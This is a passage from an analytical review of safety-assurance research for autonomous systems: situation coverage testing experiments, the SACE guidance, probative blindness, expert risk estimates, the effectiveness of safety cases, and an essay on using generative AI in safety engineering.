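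Alexander and colleagues likewise argue that filling a box supports a general claim only if the robot would behave similarly, or at least fail similarly, in every situation that belongs in that box. They call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis and want a theory to justify it, perhaps based on what has caused trouble for similar robots. In their example, a tester could fill all 60 boxes without running the case that reveals a fault, because the fault might also depend on speed, timing or direction. They say it is "quite unclear" how much confidence a score below 100 per cent should give. They add that experiments can expose a measure's weaknesses but cannot establish that it is adequate for safety-critical use.

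They also advise against relying on situation coverage alone. They write that testing by itself cannot support a claim that software has dangerous failures less often than once in 10,000 hours, though it can contribute to a much stronger claim alongside other evidence. For comparison, one fatality per 100 million miles, at 25 miles per hour, is one per 4 million hours.

### Does it find more faults than random testing?

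In 2015, Alexander and his co-authors expected experiments to show that situation coverage is a cost-effective way to find faults. So far, direct comparisons with random testing have not shown this. These comparisons use seeded faults, which experimenters deliberately put into the software to see whether the tests find them.

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) compared coverage-guided and random testing of a simple car that had to find a target on a computer-generated road map. Maps were sorted into 216 boxes by three distances, such as the distance from the start to the target. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that filled a new box, while the random method ran every map it generated until it had used the same computing time. The coverage-guided method filled about 80 per cent of the boxes and the random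 method 36 per cent, but both found all seven seeded faults. The average map revealed 5.05 faults with coverage guidance and 4.50 without.

The experiment had little chance of showing better results for coverage. The car had an accident or broke a driving rule in about a third of runs even without a seeded fault, so Hawkins and Alexander had chosen seven easy faults from a set of 20 to be able to detect them at all. The amount of coverage explained only 17 per cent of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

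The next comparison used CARLA, a realistic open-source driving simulator. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, sent a car with a single camera into a T-junction where another car would cross its path. The tests varied the routes, which had 12 combinations, and eight environmental features, such as fog and rain, which had six values each. The coverage-guided method favoured the values it had used least. Without seeded faults, the car crashed in 30 of 100 runs under both coverage-guided and random generation. With seeded faults, random generation caused slightly more crashes each time.

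Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were too easy. They repeated the experiment with milder versions and expected coverage to win:

| Setting | Normal | 2021 fault | 2021 crashes per 100 runs (coverage / random) | 2023 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum confidence to count as a car | 0.70 | 0.95 | 58 / 69 | 0.80 |
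| Part of the image where a car counts as a hazard | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 51 / 54 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance threshold for braking | 2.5 | 1 | 37 / 40 | 1.5 |

Random generation again did at least as well. With the milder braking fault, the coverage-guided runs produced 27 failures, fewer than with no seeded fault. The number of background crashes evidently varied by more than this fault's effect, so the result is weak evidence about either method. Even the largest gap in 2021, 69 crashes against 58, is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. Proma and Alexander conclude that at least this implementation of situation coverage has no advantage.

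This may be because the method balanced the values of each feature separately, which random generation also does fairly well. If random choices are uniform, 100 runs have about a 0.2 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 12 route combinations. The features have about 20 million combinations, and neither method covered a meaningful share of them. A method that targeted untested pairs, as in the warehouse example, might do better, but these experiments did not include one.

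Tahir and Alexander see another benefit in coverage, which gives a more reliable failure rate for each situation because it tests each about equally often. The benefit is real but modest, since 100 runs allow only about eight for each route combination. Four crashes in eight runs are compatible with a true crash rate from 16 to 84 per cent.

### From coverage to predicted risk

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) applied the method to a drone that surveys an underground mine. They designed it to address SACE's question of whether the test cases cover enough of the operating scenarios. Their grid has five features with two values each. The features are whether the drone must turn a corner, meets an obstacle, flies near a wall, has light, and has a person nearby. The grid gives 32 situations, while the full ODM for the mine leads to thousands.

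Earlier studies had often chosen their seeded faults unsystematically. The SCALOFT paper derives three faults from guidewords used in an established form of hazard analysis, such as "late" and "more". The first made the drone detect people three seconds late, the second falsely reported a collision to it every 20 seconds, and the third increased the distance at which it treated a waypoint as reached. Each fault led to a violation of a safety requirement, and SCALOFT detected all three. This shows that the monitoring works for those faults, but it is weak evidence about others, because a method that catches only 37 per cent of plausible faults would still catch three out of three about 5 per cent of the time. The paper also does not compare SCALOFT with another method.

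The drone crashed in total darkness with no seeded fault, which matters for the latest experiment. Proma is the sole author of *Targeting the Right Situations* (2026), which reports the experiment, but Alexander co-wrote the earlier paper on its method. The method uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, so a tunnel can be "fairly narrow". Rules based on expert knowledge give each situation a risk score, and the tester runs only situations that score above 0.7. Proma made five faulty versions of the drone's control software and tested each one ten times with risk-guided tests and ten times with random tests. The risk-guided tests detected the fault in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 12 of 50 for the random tests.

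The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it does not show that the seeded faults caused the extra failures. High-risk situations include poor light and narrow tunnels, where a drone with sound software might also crash. The study reports no runs of the unmodified software in the same situations, so it is unclear how many of the 48 detections were due to the faults.

Risk-guided testing may well find faults sooner, which helps developers fix them, but that would not support a claim about coverage, because the method deliberately skips situations that the experts consider safe. In 2015 Alexander and colleagues argued for diverse testing because people do not always know which situations will be difficult for a robot. Proma and Alexander had objected on similar grounds to an earlier method that searched for safety problems, because they thought it would be hard to argue from its results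 that the testing had been thorough.

### Seeded faults and simulators as evidence

Researchers can compare test methods by seeding software with known faults. A method that misses them has a weakness, while finding them shows that it can find faults of that kind. However, real software contains faults that nobody chose, and the number of seeded faults found does not directly estimate how many faults remain. The software also has to be reliable enough for an extra fault to stand out, and the simulated cars were not.

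Simulated tests have a similar asymmetry, because a crash gives engineers something specific to check on the real robot, whereas a success is evidence only to the extent that the simulation resembles the world. Tahir and Alexander gave their simulated car its exact position, so their tests could not reveal errors in satellite navigation. The simulated mine in SCALOFT comes from laser scans of a laboratory replica. The scans are good evidence for the shape of the tunnels, but not for how dust would affect the drone's camera.

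Alexander's group valued simulation in 2009 for its safety and scale. Hawkins and colleagues add that it lets engineers start testing before the robot exists. The 2026 version explicitly requires developers to justify that their simulation tools and models are valid enough for the claims they make. Developers can strengthen the evidence by feeding the simulation inputs from real components, such as the robot's own camera. In an outline of its simulation research on cars, the University of York also lists formal analysis, software tests, and driving on closed courses and public roads among the evidence a safety case needs.

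### What SACE leaves out

SACE's top claim covers the system's entire operational life, but its activities stop at deployment. The warehouse robot's developer may justify the assumption that staff do not run, and the owner may later hire temporary workers who do. Somebody then has to notice the change and reassess the robot, but SACE doesn't give the developer guidance on how to organise that.

SACE also deals with one autonomous system at a time. It considers how that system interacts with others, but not the problems that arise when several work together. Two robots carrying a long crate together could each have a sound safety case and still drop it if one brakes before the other. The problem is harder when the systems are designed separately, because no single developer controls both.

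Finally, Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists. They explain that one is hard to find because people may accept a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one, and because autonomy can bring new risks along with its benefits. BIG's ethical argument gives affected people or their representatives a part in such trade-offs, but it does not set the threshold. Hawkins and colleagues observe that the occupants of a self-driving car and other road users bear the risk, while the engineers who build the car judge whether it is acceptable. They ask developers to record and communicate the basis for that judgement, but the engineers still make the decision.

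## Whether safety analysis produces knowledge

Safety work is only useful if it can change what people believe about a system or how they build it. Alexander has long asked whether it does, and whether a machine could do it instead. Alexander's publication list includes a 2006 paper with Kelly called *Can we Remove the Human from Hazard Analysis?*

### Probative blindness

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activity that provides assurance even where nothing warrants it. In a companion paper, they say such activities increase the appearance of assurance while being "unable to provide useful assessment". Andrew Rae is a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia and a former member of York's safety research group.

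Suppose an engineer measures the warehouse robot's stopping distance on a dry floor, although the robot also works on a wet loading bay. The engineer is honest and the measurements are accurate, but they can't reveal that the robot slides in the wet. Inventing the figures would be fraud, and misreading the tape measure would be a plain error that a colleague would probably notice by repeating the test. Here, a colleague who repeated the test on a dry floor would get the same reassuring result.

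Suppose a manager is 80 per cent sure that a design is safe and sends it to a review that passes 98 per cent of safe designs. According to probability theory, a pass should raise the manager's confidence to 95 per cent if the review passes 20 per cent of unsafe designs, but to only 81 per cent if it passes 90 per cent of them. If it passes 98 per cent of them, a pass should not change the manager's confidence. The danger is that the manager will become 95 per cent confident after a pass from any of the three reviews.

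The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, fits this description. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that many of those involved had treated it largely as paperwork, because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after the type had flown for about 30 years. People who start from that assumption are unlikely to look for evidence against it.

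Bishop (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, suggested that probative blindness might also apply to the events behind that fire, but described it more broadly, as people ignoring contrary evidence or not seeking it. A test that could never have failed needs to be replaced, whereas if managers ignore a failed test, the test worked and the remedy is to change who can stop the project.

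### What experts can estimate

Many safety analyses contain numbers that nobody has measured, such as the chance that a robot will crush someone in a given year, and engineers often ask experts to estimate them. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research from several disciplines to find out whether these estimates deserve the trust they get. They conclude that expert judgement may plausibly deserve special standing, but only about well-understood, local causal mechanisms. A brake engineer can predict how far a loaded robot will slide on wet concrete, but has no comparable basis for estimating how often someone will be standing in its path when the camera is dirty.

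Experts might also know more facts or forecast better than others, but major accidents are too rare to provide many relevant facts or to show who forecasts well. Even insurance underwriters, who dealt with death rates at work, did only slightly better than lay people when a researcher tested them on the subject. When experts estimate something that nobody knows yet, they tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

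Experts also need feedback to improve, but they rarely get it in safety work. Standards for safety-critical systems set target failure rates too low to demonstrate, so nobody finds out whether an estimate was right. Rae and Alexander argue that an expert's probability estimate is then really an endorsement of the design and the process behind it.

Asking several experts helps because averaging their estimates cancels errors in opposite directions, though it does not remove a bias they share. Suppose the true yearly chance of a failure is 4 per cent, and two experts estimate 1 and 9 per cent. Their errors are 3 and 5 points, or 4 on average, but the average of their estimates is 5 per cent, which is only 1 point out. If they had estimated 6 and 10 per cent, their average of 8 would be 4 points out, no better on average than choosing one of the two estimates at random.

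Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining opinions produce better risk forecasts. They cite a review of more than thirty papers on maritime accidents that fed expert opinions into networks of linked probabilities. Most of the papers suggested that the method was more objective, but none provided evidence that it was more accurate. Rae and Alexander worry that such methods make estimates look more valid than they are.

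They also advise less confidence where experts disagree. More recently, Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs, which complicates this advice. Wide disagreement means that some experts are wrong, but the panel's average may still be good.

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* recommends describing risks and the evidence about them more, and quantifying them less. This would make it harder to pass off a guess as a measurement. However, a developer who can afford to fix only one of two hazards still has to compare them. The authors also concede that one version of their proposal is incompatible with regulations that set numerical risk targets.

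The problem grows when developers combine many judgements. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a seven-part fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, a developer needs 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 97 per cent confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion falls to 81 per cent. The result therefore depends on whether someone can tell 97 per cent confidence from 99.3 per cent, and research on expert judgement gives little reason to think anyone can.

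### Do safety cases work?

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli and colleagues, a York group that included Alexander, applied the same scepticism to safety cases. They found very little serious research into whether the effort that goes into a safety case would do more good elsewhere. The main study of effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which people described their own practice. Accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". The group warns that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy", though it doesn't conclude that safety cases are useless.

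They propose that researchers set out rival step-by-step explanations of how safety cases affect safety, then look for evidence about each step. For example, writing the argument might expose a contradiction that changes how the designers see the system and so leads them to change the design. Researchers could observe this within one project, whereas accidents are too rare to provide much evidence.

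The paper outlines a study that would compare a safety case in GSN with a hazard log and with the documents that an aviation software standard requires. The study would cover a conventional aircraft braking system and software that lets an unmanned aircraft taxi by itself. Researchers would first ask whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count safety events involving the software over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference to the familiar brakes but improves the safety of the new taxiing system. Another is that too much formality makes things worse, because people find it harder to discuss the argument. The paper acknowledges that such a study would be expensive and describes case studies as more practical.

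York may not be the best place to run it. Provan and Rae discuss a conflict of interest in their podcast episode *Are safety cases an impending crisis?* Rae points out that York's group largely invented the modern safety case and has long promoted it. If regulators want safety cases because academics recommended them, asking regulators what they need is circular. Rae also describes the three authors as the most consistently sceptical members of the group, though Rae is a former colleague, so not a neutral judge.

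A first step would be to observe what safety engineers do. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020), which Alexander co-wrote, argues that safety science is stagnating for lack of empirical progress and should describe work before prescribing changes to it.

### Alexander's argument about generative AI

*Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026) applies similar ideas to generative AI, which produces text, images or program code. The essay, which York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy published on 12 May, contains opinion and argument but no new experiments. Alexander starts from the premise that people understand this technology less fully than they understood earlier computer systems, and find it hard to predict where it will work well or badly. They still have to decide now whether to use it.

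His advice depends on how serious a mistake would be and how easily someone would notice it. A company that wants a picture in place of clip art can use an ordinary tool without any formal process. If it uses generative AI to decide who gets credit or housing, to train people to use its product or to summarise the results of medical investigations, it should identify likely failures and assess their impact. It needs ways to prevent those failures, or to detect and limit the ones that still happen, and it must monitor whether these measures work. Alexander warns that this may take as much effort as building custom software, and that a use that worked well in a prototype may not be viable.

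He is more cautious about safety engineering, and the argument has three premises:

- Hazard analysis, writing a safety case and similar activities are valuable because they discover things that people did not know.
- The documents they produce "are not the point", and some of their contents are of doubtful validity.
- Nobody can judge from the result alone how well the discovery went.

Alexander concludes that engineers may be able to benefit from generative AI in this work but should approach it "with great caution".

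His example of doubtful content is the probability at the top of a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause a larger one. Suppose the robot's camera misses a person once in 100 encounters and its bumper switch fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, they happen together once in 100,000 encounters. An engineer drawing the tree might notice that the camera and the switch share a power cable. The failures are then not independent and the number is wrong, but the engineer has found something to fix.

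Alexander warns most strongly about direct control of safety-critical behaviour, such as choosing a patient's treatment or turning spoken instructions into the movements of a car. He thinks these uses "could be extremely dangerous", because safety would depend on a technology with almost none of the guarantees that engineers rely on. Before any such use, he wants laboratory research, cross-industry standards and specialised methods of safety analysis, and he says the road "will be, and should be, long". In the essay, he doesn't weigh the harm that waiting could do. If a system would prevent more harm than it caused, delay would harm people too, but nobody can know whether it would without much of the preparation that Alexander recommends.

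### Do the premises hold?

The following objections and tests are not Alexander's. The claim that these activities lead to discoveries could mean that they produce information new to everyone, or that they teach the engineers who do them. A language model could produce new information. If it pointed out that the robot's laser scanner may not detect a glass door, the developer could fix the problem, and the warehouse would be safer regardless of who found it. Maintenance staff and regulators also use hazard lists they did not help write.

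The engineers would not necessarily learn anything from the model's list, even if it were perfect, so better models alone would not remove the concern. This matters later, when the owner hires temporary workers who run and somebody has to remember that the 5-metre detection requirement assumed walking. But how much engineers learn from writing safety cases is an empirical question, which Alexander's essay treats as settled. In 2021 he and his co-authors wrote that observational studies could show how far safety cases work by helping engineers understand their system.

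An experiment could test whether safety analysis produces knowledge. One team would analyse a warehouse robot's hazards unaided, while another reviewed and corrected a model's draft. Researchers would count the hazards each team found, then change something about the warehouse and see which team noticed that a requirement no longer held. Comparing the model's list with one written by experts would not be enough, because it would assess only the document and give the model no credit for a hazard the experts had missed.

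The premise about judging results is too strong. A reviewer can easily reject a hazard list for a robot that doesn't mention hitting people, but showing that a list is complete is much harder. Suppose one analyst finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 24 in common. If they worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they found 46, so about four remain. In practice both will find the obvious hazards, which makes the estimate too low. Two runs of the same language model may also miss the same hazards. The reviewer therefore has to know how the analysts produced the lists, which largely supports Alexander.

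Formal verification is different because if a language model writes a proof that a computer can check step by step, nobody needs to know how the model found it or whether anyone learned from it. Alexander's list of safety engineering tasks doesn't include verification, so such proofs would limit how far the argument extends but wouldn't refute it.

Someone must still decide whether the proved property is the right one. A proof that a program never crashes from a memory error does not show that the program calculates the right answers. A proof that the warehouse robot always brakes within half a second of detecting a person would not show that 5 metres is far enough away to detect a runner. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, hazard analysis becomes more important, because engineers use it to decide what to prove.

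### The case for documents

If the purpose of safety analysis is knowledge rather than documents, guidance that requires many documents may encourage the wrong work. SACE, which Alexander co-wrote, requires a named document or record at many steps. A developer under pressure could fill them all in without learning anything. Generative AI makes this easier, so polished text no longer shows even that somebody spent time on the subject.

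The best reply is that writing a safety case forces people to state their assumptions. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, which argues that preparing a safety case helps to expose implicit assumptions and judgements about acceptable risk, and that a written case is easier to review and challenge. Some critics say that safety cases encourage people to look only for evidence that a system is safe. Rae replies that anyone who controls a hazard is already implicitly claiming to make the system safer. Defenders of safety cases would rather make that claim explicit so that a regulator can check it.

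This is a good defence of documents, but it covers two separate benefits: the writer discovers assumptions, and a reader can challenge them. If a model writes the safety case, the developer may lose the first benefit while the second remains, which makes independent challenge more important. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends giving reviewers the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning.

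The reply is also stronger for some documents than for others. A test log that must include abandoned runs can reveal that the robot's camera keeps slipping, whereas a form that requires only confirmation that testing is complete has no place to record the problem.
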